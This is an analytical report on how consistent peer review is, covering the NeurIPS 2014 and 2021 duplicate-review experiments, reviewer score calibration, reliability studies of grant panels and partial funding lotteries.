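Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence predicted 20%. A week before they announced the result, they opened the question to the public. *Can you predict the degree of consistency of NIPS reviewers?* (2014), by the prediction site SciCast, linked to a page on the site where anyone could forecast the percentage of duplicated papers that would get inconsistent decisions.

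These forecasts were all of the disagreement rate, and the result was close to what the chairs expected. But Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who attended the conference, reported that most people he spoke to had expected about 30% of accepted papers to change and were shocked by the real figure. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, a flip rate of 30% means a disagreement rate of only 15%, while Cortes's forecast of 25% disagreement means a flip rate of 50%. The people Price spoke to had therefore expected much less disagreement than the chairs had.

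Price's blog post did more than anything else to make the result famous. *Blogs on the NIPS Experiment* (2015), which Lawrence compiled a month later, lists eight posts, including one by a member of the programme committee and one by someone whose paper was duplicated. Most of these posts discussed a flip rate that was too high.

### Why the first estimates were too high

The chairs had announced that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, but outsiders did not have the full table. In *The NIPS Experiment*, Price (2014) assumed that each committee accepted 22.5% of its papers, the conference's target, which would be 37 or 38 papers. With 43 split papers, both committees could then have accepted only about 16 of the same papers, and the flip rate would be about 57%. Price concluded that most papers at NIPS would be rejected if the conference repeated its review.

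Others soon used the same reasoning. Lance Fortnow repeated the inferred split of 16, 43 and 107 papers in *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), on the Computational Complexity blog. John Langford, who had helped run another large machine learning conference, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the flip rate, which he called "arbitrariness", was about 60%. François used 60% and 22.5% as the data for his statistical analysis.

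But the committees had accepted 26% of the duplicated papers, and both had accepted 22 of them, not 16. The flip rate is 25.9% divided by twice the acceptance rate, so an acceptance rate of 22.5% gives 57% and one of 26.2% gives 49%.

| Estimate | Acceptance rate | Flip rate | 95% interval | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 22.5% | 57% | 40–75% | 77.5% |
| Langford, in Communications of the ACM | 22% | about 60% | none given | 78% |
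| François | 22.5% | 61% | 43–73% | 77.5% |
| Lawrence, from the full table | 26% | 49% | 36–62% | 74% |

The correction is modest. Langford had observed that the flip rate was much closer to the lottery's rate than to zero, and the corrected flip rate of 49% is still closer to the lottery's 74% than to zero. However, Price's claim that most accepted papers would be rejected on a second try no longer follows, because the best estimate is now about half.

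### How little 166 papers can show

Lawrence calculated the wide intervals in the table by simulation. The two committees could both accept a duplicated paper, both reject it, or split. He started by treating every combination of probabilities for these three outcomes as equally likely, then updated on the counts of 22, 101 and 43. He drew 10,000 sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculated the accept precision for each, which gave 0.51 ± 0.13. A rerun of the conference would therefore accept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers again. A lottery would accept 25% of them again, which is well below that range, so the committees clearly did better than chance.

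The flip rate has such a wide interval because only the 65 papers that at least one committee accepted count towards it. Halving the interval would take about four times as many duplicates, or two fifths of everything submitted in 2014. The disagreement rate uses all 166 papers, so its margin is narrower, at about 7 percentage points either way. (Lawrence gives 9, because his variance formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus. The margin on the flip rate comes from the simulated draws, which don't use that formula.)

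The counts say even less about what kind of process produced them. François, whose model has committees flip a coin for every paper that meets a basic standard, estimated that 56% of submissions met it, but his interval ran from 34% to 83%. He then tried a version in which committees always accept the best 5% of the passable papers, and the data favoured it over the simpler one by a ratio of only 1.31, which he called "barely worth mentioning". Price found three accounts that all reproduced his figures:

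- Half of the submissions are clear rejections, and the committees toss a coin for the others.
- 7% are clear acceptances, and the other 93% are a lottery.
- 6% are clear acceptances, 25% are clear rejections, and the rest are a lottery.

François's advice to accept every paper that meets the standard suits the first account, in which reviewers can't identify good papers. It doesn't suit the second, because reviewers who can't identify bad papers can't tell which papers meet the standard.

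### What people thought it meant

Langford pointed out that a high flip rate doesn't prove unfairness, since a lottery is fair in one sense. He also argued that a flip rate of zero isn't worth aiming for, because a conference could achieve it by accepting papers according to the last digits of a checksum of the file. He thought that NIPS might be so broad that its reviewers disagreed about what was important. He took some comfort that new authors now had proof that a rejection could be arbitrary and need not be so discouraged by one. Price concluded that hiring and tenure committees should give less weight to conference acceptances.

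Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, was less troubled. In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), he argued that papers have different merits that appeal to different people, and that a programme committee is putting together a varied and interesting programme. He rejected the idea that each paper has a quality score and the committee's job is to find those above a line. Perfect agreement would have worried him as a sign of groupthink.

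Lawrence replied in the comments that he and Cortes had gone through the split papers, mainly to see whether the committee that rejected a paper had found a fatal flaw that the other had missed. They found no such case, and the differences mostly seemed to be matters of reviewers' opinion. This supports Barak's view, though the check could only catch flaws that some reviewer had noticed and written down.

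Barak's view explains why committees disagree, but it doesn't help an author whose paper would have appealed to one committee but was assigned to the other. The view can also be tested. If reviewers differ mostly in taste, much of the variation in their scores should depend on the particular pairing of reviewer and paper, and Cortes and Lawrence already had a way to estimate how much does.

### The score model

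Some reviewers are harsh and some are generous, and a paper that draws three harsh ones is unlucky. NIPS had been correcting for this since at least 2002, when John Platt, then an area chair, fitted a simple model to the scores. Lawrence explains the 2014 version in *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014). He and Cortes worked it out independently and found that it was nearly identical to the one their predecessors had used in 2013. The score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is a sum of three parts:

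score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*f* is the quality of the paper, which Lawrence calls objective because the model assumes it is the same for every reviewer. The reviewer offset, *b*, is the reviewer's tendency to score all papers high or low. The subjective component, *e*, is the rest of the score, which reflects this reviewer's particular view of this paper and may come from expertise, taste or mood.

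There are too few scores to estimate all of these separately, since most reviewers scored about four papers and the conference had around 6,000 reviews in total. The model therefore assumes that each part follows a normal distribution and estimates only the average score and three variances. Two reviewers' scores for one paper share only *f*, so their covariance gives the variance of quality. One reviewer's scores for two papers share only *b*, so their covariance gives the variance of the offsets. The remaining variance comes from the subjective component.

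| Part of the score | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Paper quality | 1.28 | 46% |
| Reviewer offset | 0.24 | 9% |
| Subjective component | 1.27 | 46% |

The offsets have a standard deviation of about half a point on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.1 points each for quality and the subjective component. After the model removes the offsets, quality and the subjective component each account for almost exactly half of the remaining variance. The claim that NeurIPS review scores are 50% subjective comes from this result.

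The chairs used the model while the conference was still under way. Area chairs saw the corrected scores beside the raw ones. To find the borderline papers, the chairs drew 1,000 sets of corrected scores, accepted the top papers in each set, and counted how often each paper was accepted. They spent most of their calls with the area chairs on papers with a chance between 10% and 90%. Because corrected scores still include the subjective component, a 95% chance meant that this committee's reviewers liked the paper even after allowing for their offsets, not that 95% of committees would accept it.

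Lawrence later used the 50% figure to simulate a conference. He gave each of 100,000 imaginary papers a quality score and added an equally variable subjective component for each reviewer. Two committees then averaged their own reviewers' scores and accepted the top papers. With three reviewers per committee and an acceptance rate of 23%, the simulated committees agreed on about 62% of the accepted papers, while the real committees agreed on 51%. Lawrence's interval of 38% to 64% only just includes the simulated value, so the real decisions alone don't rule out the simulation.

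### Testing the 50% figure

Lawrence argues in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that the experiment supports the model, because the two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at roughly 50% (0.544 for raw scores and 0.546 for corrected ones).

These two halves measure different things. In the model, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. The experiment compared the averages of about three reviewers on each side, and averages should agree more closely. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the committees' averages should have correlated at

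(3 × 0.50) / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

The two committees' scores correlated at 0.55. The predicted correlation is this report's own calculation from Lawrence's published variances. Leaving the offsets in lowers it only to 0.72. With 166 papers, the margin of error around 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between the predicted and actual correlations.

The decisions also fit the lower correlation. If scores follow a normal curve and each committee accepts its top 26%, both committees would accept the same 28 of the 166 papers at a correlation of 0.75, and the same 22 at a correlation of 0.54. They actually agreed on 22. The average scores alone can therefore account for how much the committees disagreed, and the model overestimated how well those averages would agree.

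The likely reason is discussion. Lawrence fitted the model to the scores as they stood on 6 September, three days before the decisions went out. By then reviewers had read the authors' replies, debated the papers with one another, and had the chance to change their scores. The model counts any convergence within a committee as quality, even if three other reviewers would have converged on a different score.

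A little convergence between reviewers during discussion would be enough to produce the whole gap. By the Spearman-Brown formula, committees of three whose averages correlate at 0.55 have a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29. Suppose that was the true value before discussion, and that each reviewer then moved a quarter of the way towards the group's average. The averages would not change, so the correlation between committees would still be 0.55. But the variance within each committee would fall by almost half, and the model's estimate of reliability would rise to 0.50. On this account, about 70% of the variance in the reviewers' original scores, after removing the offsets, was subjective, and discussion reduced that share to 50%.

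Lawrence's data give some support to this. He tracked the correlation between the two committees' scores over the summer and found that it dropped as late reviews came in and never quite returned to its level at the reviewing deadline, even after the discussions. He thought the early part of the series needed more analysis. If the pattern holds up, discussion increased agreement within each committee without bringing the two committees closer to each other.

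Shared tastes are another possible cause. Area chairs suggested many of the reviewers, and if a paper's three reviewers tended to come from the same circle, they would have shared some tastes before any discussion. The model would count the resulting agreement as quality too. Fitting it to the scores from late July, before the authors replied, would help to separate the two causes, because those scores would reflect shared tastes but not discussion. In either case, 1.28 is not the variance of something that every reviewer would recognise in a paper.

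This undermines a shortcut that Price recommended. Jacob Abernethy, who had been an area chair, had suggested the model of quality plus noise to him. Price noted that if this model holds, a conference can estimate the randomness of its decisions without reviewing any paper twice, by comparing how much scores vary within papers with how much they vary between papers. He had estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was between one and four times that of the real differences between papers. The fitted variances give a ratio of about 1.1, near the low end of his range. A conference that relied on the shortcut in 2014 would have expected a rerun to accept more than 60% of the same papers, but the duplicate reviews showed that it would accept only about half.

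### Agreement on different questions

Reviewers gave three numerical scores for each paper, and the committees agreed more on some than on others. The main score rated the paper's quality from 1 to 10, and another rated the reviewer's own confidence from 1 to 5. The third was an impact score, which the previous year's chairs had introduced to make reviewers consider whether a paper could change its field. A 2 meant the work might have a major impact on part of the community, and a 1 meant it was incremental, even if it was well done.

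| Question | Correlation between the committees' averages |
|---|---|
| Quality (1–10) | 0.54 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 0.39 |
| Impact (1 or 2) | 0.27 |

Confidence had the second-highest correlation between the committees, at 0.39, which is odd because reviewers were rating themselves. No reviewer served on both committees, so the correlation would be close to zero if confidence depended only on the person. Some papers must therefore tend to make reviewers confident and others tend to make them unsure. Clear writing is one plausible reason, which Lawrence suggested when he later compared the scores with citations and found that confidence had some relationship with them. Difficult or unusual subjects would have the same effect if neither committee had many experts on them.

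The low correlation for impact is weak evidence that experts can agree on whether a paper is well made but not on whether it will matter, though that may be true. Reviewers rated impact with a yes-or-no question, which leaves out most of what they think, and that alone lowers the correlation. If reviewers had agreed about impact as well as they did about quality, and had given the higher mark to between a tenth and a fifth of papers, the committees' averages would have correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.35. The observed correlation of 0.27 has a margin of error from about 0.12 to 0.41, which includes that range. A ten-point impact scale would have allowed a fair comparison with quality.

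## Grant panels compared with one another, 2011 to 2026

A grant panel reviews a single batch of proposals, and its members usually discuss them before voting, whereas a conference such as NeurIPS spreads thousands of papers over hundreds of area chairs, and the people judging them never meet as one group. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the NIH's process. After the three assigned reviewers have given preliminary scores, staff rank the applications by their average, and the panel discusses only the top half. The three reviewers explain their scores, the whole panel joins the discussion, and the three announce final scores. The other members then vote in private, normally staying between the lowest and highest of the three final scores and saying so if they don't. The application's score is the average of all the votes, multiplied by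 ten.

Panels discuss many more applications than can be funded. Erosheva and colleagues put the funded share at roughly the top 18%, so the decisions that matter most are between applications that reviewers already think are strong. The NeurIPS data left open whether discussion improves a committee's judgment or only makes its members agree, and the same question applies to grant panels.

### Redrawing one panel's votes

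In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (2011), Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke estimated, without convening a second panel, how much random variation in panel members' votes could change funding decisions. They ran simulations based on the votes that panel members at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council had cast on 2,705 proposals in 2009. About 9% of proposals were always funded, 61% never were and 29% sometimes were. Of the 620 proposals that the council had funded, 59% were not funded in some of the simulations.

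The 59% figure counts a proposal that lost once in a hundred simulations the same as one that lost half the time, so it isn't a flip rate, and the true flip rate could be much lower. The method could also understate the flip rate, because panel members vote after hearing the same discussion. Simulated panels built from their votes all reflect that discussion, while a fresh panel might have had a different one. Graves and his colleagues also found that larger panels were more reliable, as *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* summarises. Averaging more votes should have this effect if the votes are independent, but after a discussion they probably aren't.

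### Two panels in Finland and four in the United States

In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues tested whether discussion makes grant panels more consistent. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers at the Academy of Finland's health research council to two panels, and both panels reviewed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve agreement between the panels. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, agreement was 0.23 both for the scores the panels settled on after discussion and for the averages of the reviewers' individual scores.

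*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists this 0.23 with single-reviewer reliabilities, such as the 0.19 and 0.21 from Australia. But the 0.23 measures agreement between panels, so agreement between two individual reviewers was probably even lower.

The NIH doesn't let researchers into its meetings, so Pier and colleagues staged four panels of their own to study how discussion changes scores. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and a retired NIH official to run the panels. Three panels met in person and one met by video. They reviewed 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed, and each panel assigned three reviewers to every application it received. Of the 37 participants who filled in a survey afterwards, 78% rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one.

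Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, uses the same scale, and works for numerical scores and more than two raters.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

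Different panels' scores for the same applications were no more similar than chance would produce, even though one panel's final votes, seen alone, would make the process look excellent. If 0.67 were a true single-reviewer reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula would give the average of ten votes a reliability of 0.95. The NeurIPS 2014 scores hinted at the same pattern, and Pier and colleagues could observe it directly.

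Two panels gave the application that Pier and colleagues call Molloy the same preliminary average, 3.0, where lower scores are better. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4, and the chair remarked that a 4 was a very high score given the serious concerns that people had raised. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. That panel's final score was 50 and the other panel's was 30, on a scale from 10 to 90. Pier and colleagues counted 71 such exchanges about what a score ought to mean, 15 of which began with someone challenging a reviewer's number. Seven of the 15 took place in the panel with the Molloy exchange, which started with the best average scores of the four panels and ended with the worst. One panel isn't enough evidence that the challenges caused the change, but a group could plausibly develop its own idea of what a 4 means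 in this way.

Pier and colleagues also make the stronger claim that panels agree less after discussion than before, which is doubtful. It rests partly on 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 before discussion to 1.31 after it (p = 0.051). But this comparison includes only the panels that discussed each application, and a panel discussed an application only if its own three reviewers had scored it well, so those panels' preliminary scores were bound to be similar. The published table also has scores from panels that read the same 12 applications but did not discuss them. With those panels included, the average gap before discussion was already 1.31, though this overstates the gap a little because adding panels can only widen a range. The drop in alpha has a similar problem, since final scores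 exist only for the applications that a panel discussed.

Discussion didn't bring the panels closer together, although Pier and colleagues had expected it to, but there isn't good evidence that it moved them further apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* likewise concludes from the earlier studies of larger panels that discussion reduces the differences between individual reviewers without making the final score more reliable.

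Choosing which applications to discuss may do more damage than the discussion itself. In the published table, 16 of the 25 applications were discussed by some panels and set aside by others. The application with the best average final score, called Wu, got a final score from only one panel, because the other two that read it had set it aside. At a real agency, either of those two panels would have ended its chances without discussion.

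In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers rated panel discussions well for clearing up differences of opinion and for informing members who hadn't read the proposal, although some complained that those members took little part. Reviewers who change a score after a good argument feel they have learned something, but they have no way of knowing that another panel heard a different argument.

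### Twenty-five applications and no agreement

The group's best-known paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), came a year later. It examined the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications before any discussion. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's rating was zero, meaning that two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of two different applications. Pier and colleagues concluded that the result of a review appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

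The critiques didn't agree either. Reviewers who found more weaknesses in an application tended to give it a worse score, but each reviewer translated weaknesses into scores differently. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one of the researchers said this was what had surprised the team.

Erosheva and colleagues object that all 25 applications came from projects the NIH eventually funded, so the pool was too narrow for reliability to mean much. The effect they showed with NIH proposals also appeared at the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which reviews proposals for other organisations. Single-reviewer reliability there was 0.37 for all 72 proposals in one programme, but about zero when the analysis was limited to any top-scoring share smaller than 74%. Erosheva and colleagues also argue that the NIH asks reviewers to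 place an application on a scale that covers everything anyone might submit. Reviewers who score four strong applications as 2, 3, 2 and 3 haven't been asked to rank them, and might do better if they were.

Pier and colleagues had conceded part of this, saying that they couldn't tell whether their results would apply to a full set of applications. But "all funded" is not quite accurate, because nine of the 25 applications in the mock panels were the original versions, which the NIH had turned down before the applicants revised them. The objection also matters less to an applicant than to a statistician, because a decision that other reviewers would probably have reversed is unreliable whatever the cause, as Hesselberg and colleagues argue.

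A narrow pool also can't easily explain the whole result. Suppose the NIH funded the top 18% of proposals by the average score of three reviewers, each with the reliability of 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues estimated for all submissions. Because that average is noisy, the funded group would keep about half of the original variance in quality (assuming normal distributions). A new reviewer reading only that group would then have a reliability of about 0.21. Pier and colleagues estimated a reliability of zero, with a 95% interval that reaches only 0.14. Either the NIH sorts proposals much better than its preliminary scores suggest, in which case the pool was very narrow, or reviewers in the mock review agreed with one another less than NIH reviewers do.

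One possible reason for the latter is that real reviewers know who the applicants are and can agree on their reputations, while the mock reviewers saw invented names.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) reused data from an experiment on race and gender bias in which 412 scientists each read three proposals from a set of 48. (An R01 is the NIH's standard grant for a research project.) The number of proposals isn't much larger than Pier's, but each one had about 26 reviewers, so its average score was fairly stable. The design also made it possible to distinguish harsh reviewers from weak proposals.

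The pool of proposals was also wider. Half had won funding at the first attempt, with NIH scores averaging 1.9. The other half were first versions that had failed to win funding, and those with scores averaged 3.9. Agreement was still very low. Forscher and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers, which corresponds to about 0.08 for one. They also found no difference in how reviewers treated the proposals that the NIH had funded and the ones it had rejected, according to UW–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*. This is harder to attribute to a narrow range of proposals, because the NIH's own scores for the two groups had differed by two points on average.

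| Data | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBS, all submissions (Erosheva and colleagues) | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| NIH, all submissions (Erosheva and colleagues) | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| NIH, eventually funded (Forscher and colleagues) | 48 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| NIH, eventually funded (Pier and colleagues, 2017) | 25 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| NIH, eventually funded (Pier and colleagues, 2018) | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

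Forscher's reviewers agreed somewhat better only when rating the investigator, where three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which would be reliable whether or not it is valid. They estimated that ratings of significance, meaning whether the project matters, would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

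Both sides in this dispute largely agree that preliminary scores are useful for removing the weakest proposals but not much use for ranking the strongest. Erosheva and colleagues also found that reviewers distinguish between weak proposals better than between strong ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers applying a hypothetical funding cutoff agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. These percentages, like Cicchetti's, need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The two sides disagree about whether the difficulty in ranking strong proposals could be fixed. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that funders try a separate second stage, with different reviewers or with direct comparisons between proposals in place of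 scores. This would be worth testing, and would also settle whether reviewers can't make fine distinctions or just weren't asked to.

### Other funders, and the price of more reviewers

No later study considered here has repeated the Chicago panels on a similar scale for another funder. Hesselberg and colleagues write that sending the same applications to independent panels would be the most direct test of a panel's reliability, but that it is usually too expensive and too awkward to organise. Their own study, the largest recent alternative, uses the scores that individual reviewers gave at four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024, a total of 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications before exclusions.

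| Funder | Reviewers per application | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

These funders already use more reviewers than the NIH does, and would need roughly two to three times as many to reach the usual standard for "good" reliability. At a Norwegian funder, single-reviewer reliability stayed at 0.29 even after an intervention meant to improve it. However, disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years, which Hesselberg and colleagues tentatively attribute to better matching and calibration.

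The Marie Curie programme is the exception, as its three experts agreed very closely both before and after their consensus meetings. Its evaluators suggest that this may partly reflect how good the proposals were. If so, the agreement isn't very reassuring, because bunched scores can look like agreement, as they did at the Foundation Dam.

Distributed peer review requires everyone who applies to a call to score some of the other applications, which can supply ten reviewers per proposal. *Applicants as reviewers* compared this method with an ordinary panel on one call with 140 proposals. The applicants wrote 1,387 reviews, about ten per proposal, and the panellists wrote 140, two for each of the 70 proposals on their shortlist. The average scores were almost the same, at 5.8 and 5.9.

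Matching averages are weak evidence of agreement, though, since two groups can have the same mean and rank every proposal differently. A better argument for having applicants review one another is that each proposal gets more reviews. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.23, as at the Research Council of Norway, the average of ten reviewers has a reliability of about 0.75, compared with 0.37 for two. The method took more time in total, 1,763 hours for applicants against 279 for the panel process, although each applicant spent only about five and a half hours on average and each panellist eleven. Applicants also have a conflict of interest when they score their competitors, and comparing average scores would not reveal the bias if they marked down only their closest rivals.

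Reviewers' low reliability also limits attempts to replace them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that a system that scores proposals can't be expected to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

If reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't rank the strong ones, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the proposals that fall below some standard, sometimes pick a few outstanding ones to fund directly, and leave the rest to a random draw. Forscher and colleagues suggest this for funders that won't pay for ten or more reviewers. Pier and her co-authors also suggest a partial lottery, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, although Pier added that they did not mean to imply that peer review was flawed.

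Some arguments for awarding grants by lottery would hold even if reviewers were reliable. Suppose half of all proposals deserve funding and the budget covers a fifth. Even perfect reviewers would have to turn down 60% of the deserving ones, and with a lottery those applicants would at least know the real reason they lost. A lottery also can't favor applicants for their name, university or school of thought. Forscher and colleagues cite simulations in which a lottery speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked. That result depends on the simulated reviewers systematically overlooking good projects, and reliability data can't confirm that real reviewers do.

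Unreliability alone is a weaker argument for a lottery than it sounds, because a noisy ranking is still better than none. If a funder can choose half of a group of proposals and the average score has a reliability of 0.2, as in Forscher's data, picking the top half by score achieves about 45% of the improvement in average quality that a perfect judge would achieve, while a lottery achieves none. Drawing at random among all proposals that meet a basic standard therefore discards useful information unless reliability is zero.

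The loss from using a lottery almost disappears close to the funding line. If two proposals' average scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation and reliability is 0.61, the figure for three NIH reviewers across all submissions, the proposal with the better score is really the better one 54% of the time. If the scores differ by a full standard deviation, it is 81%. A lottery is therefore defensible for the first pair but not the second, and how wide a range of scores it should cover depends mostly on how reliable the scores are.

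Several funders now use lotteries to award some of their grants. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began in 2013 with its Explorer Grants, which are small awards for unusual ideas. Assessors check only whether a proposal is viable and could be transformative, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried having a jury choose some projects in its "Experiment!" programme and a lottery choose others from the remaining shortlist. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by drawing lots among the applications that meet its quality standard.

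The Swiss National Science Foundation's method follows the statistical argument most closely. It fits a model to the reviewers' scores, similar to the one NeurIPS used to correct for harsh and generous reviewers, and estimates a plausible range for each proposal's rank. The foundation funds proposals whose range lies entirely above the funding line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and can hold a draw for those whose range crosses it. If the scores were more reliable, the ranges would be narrower and fewer proposals would depend on a draw.

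There is little evidence on how these schemes perform, and much of it concerns applicants' opinions. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme in 2020. Among respondents, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, while for other kinds of grant 40% accepted it and 37% opposed it. Applicants who had won funding favored the lottery more than those who hadn't. Most applicants also reported that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which is evidence against one of the main hopes for it, that people would stop polishing proposals once doing so no longer helped.

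A lottery may not reduce reviewing work much either. Reviewers must still read every proposal to decide which ones enter the draw, so a funder saves only the time it would have spent discussing the middle-ranked proposals. The New Zealand design saves more time because assessors answer a simpler question, but it also gives up the most information.

Other objections to lotteries concern legitimacy. A funder has to explain to taxpayers why it is drawing lots for public money, and a hiring committee may give less weight to a grant won by chance. Neither objection is evidence that the present system chooses better. Near the funding line, the present system is already partly a lottery, although applicants receive a score and a critique that make the decision look less random.

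## The larger repeat at NeurIPS 2021 and other duplicate-review tests

The NeurIPS 2014 results show how often the two committees disagreed, but little about which papers they disagreed on. Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, wanted to know whether any papers were clear accepts or rejects for everyone, and whether discussion made decisions less random. Her 2018 experiment at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), described in Communications of the ACM, was smaller but had more detailed records.

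### Clear rejects and unclear accepts at ESA

Two 12-person committees each reviewed all 51 papers in the conference's more practical track and aimed to accept 24% of them. Committee members first entered their reviews without seeing anyone else's, then discussed the papers one at a time and settled the easier cases. Finally, they compared the remaining papers with one another and voted on any still undecided. Scores ran from −2 to +2. Bast kept reminding people to update their scores when they changed their minds, so she could compare the two committees after each phase.

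The two ESA committees' lists of accepted papers overlapped by 58%. With 51 submissions and a 24% acceptance rate, each list had 12 papers, so the committees must have agreed on 7 of them, which gives a flip rate of 42% and a kappa of 0.46. This is better than NeurIPS 2014, but by less than Bast thought, because she used an early estimate of 43% for the NeurIPS overlap that assumed too low an acceptance rate. The full table gives 51%. With only 12 papers on each list, the true ESA overlap could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

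If ESA really was more consistent, one reason may be that its committee members each reviewed more papers. The committees wrote 313 reviews, about 13 per member, while most NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 scored about four papers. Bast expected larger conferences to do worse than ESA, which has a close-knit community. She also prompted people when discussions stalled, and matched the two committees for seniority, gender, topic and continent.

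Bast counted a paper as a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it −2 and nobody gave it +1 or +2. One committee had 20 of these and the other had 17, and neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. The committees agreed much less on clear accepts, which had +2 from every reviewer. Nine papers were clear accepts in one committee. The other committee rejected four of them, and only two were clear accepts in both. In the most extreme case, every reviewer in one committee gave a paper +2 and praised its strong results, while the other committee doubted that the results meant much.

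Some of this contrast follows from where the acceptance line is. If a conference takes the top quarter, the worst third of submissions is far below the line, but even a paper in the top tenth is fairly close to it, so a little noise can push it under. Bast found no natural place to draw the line above the clear rejects. If both committees had accepted only their top 10%, their selections would have overlapped by 40%. For acceptance rates between 14% and 40%, the overlap fluctuated between 54% and 70%. She concluded that the "gray zone" may include almost every paper that isn't a clear reject, and suggested that committees stop debating these papers and accept them with a probability that depends on their scores, or accept more papers.

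Her results suggest that discussing papers individually brought the two ESA committees closer together, although they never met. Discussion did not have this effect in the Finnish or mock NIH grant panels. Among papers that the ESA committees at least considered accepting, the similarity of the two rankings (Kendall's tau, where 0 is random and 1 is identical) was 0.46 before discussion, 0.63 after the committees had discussed papers individually, and 0.58 after the final comparison and vote. The rise to 0.63 was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the evidence comes from a few dozen papers at most, and NeurIPS soon ran a much larger test.

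### 882 papers at NeurIPS 2021

By 2021, submissions to NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, and many people thought that review had become noisier as a result. To check, the programme chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, as Beygelzimer and colleagues describe. They then copied each paper and split its area chairs and reviewers at random between the two copies. In 2014 the chairs had divided the whole programme committee in half once, whereas in 2021 they made a separate split for each duplicated paper. The two area chairs worked under different senior area chairs, so nobody handled both copies.

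The committees did not know about the experiment, which fixed the main flaw of the 2014 version. To hide the copies, the team at OpenReview, the website that hosted the reviews, gave them ID numbers left over from withdrawn submissions. The chairs wrote to the authors about the experiment the day before the first reviews came out and asked them to answer each set of reviews separately and keep the experiment secret. As in 2014, the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

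When the first reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects, or authors withdraw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects, or authors withdraw | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees split on 203 papers, a disagreement rate of 23.0%, while lotteries at the same acceptance rate would have split on 35.1%. The flip rate, the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected, was 50.6%. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%, compared with 17.5% in 2014. The 2014 committees accepted a larger share of the duplicated papers, and a lottery's figure would have fallen by about as much, so the drop isn't a sign of progress.

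Beygelzimer and colleagues report a "relative improvement" of 35% over the random baseline. This measure is equivalent to kappa, so kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.33 in 2014.

The table counts 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. According to the chairs' first report, published by NeurIPS in December 2021, authors were most likely to withdraw when both copies were heading for rejection. This makes the count reasonable, although neither committee finished judging these papers. Leaving them out raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% and lowers kappa to 0.31. The flip rate stays the same because it depends only on papers that at least one committee accepted.

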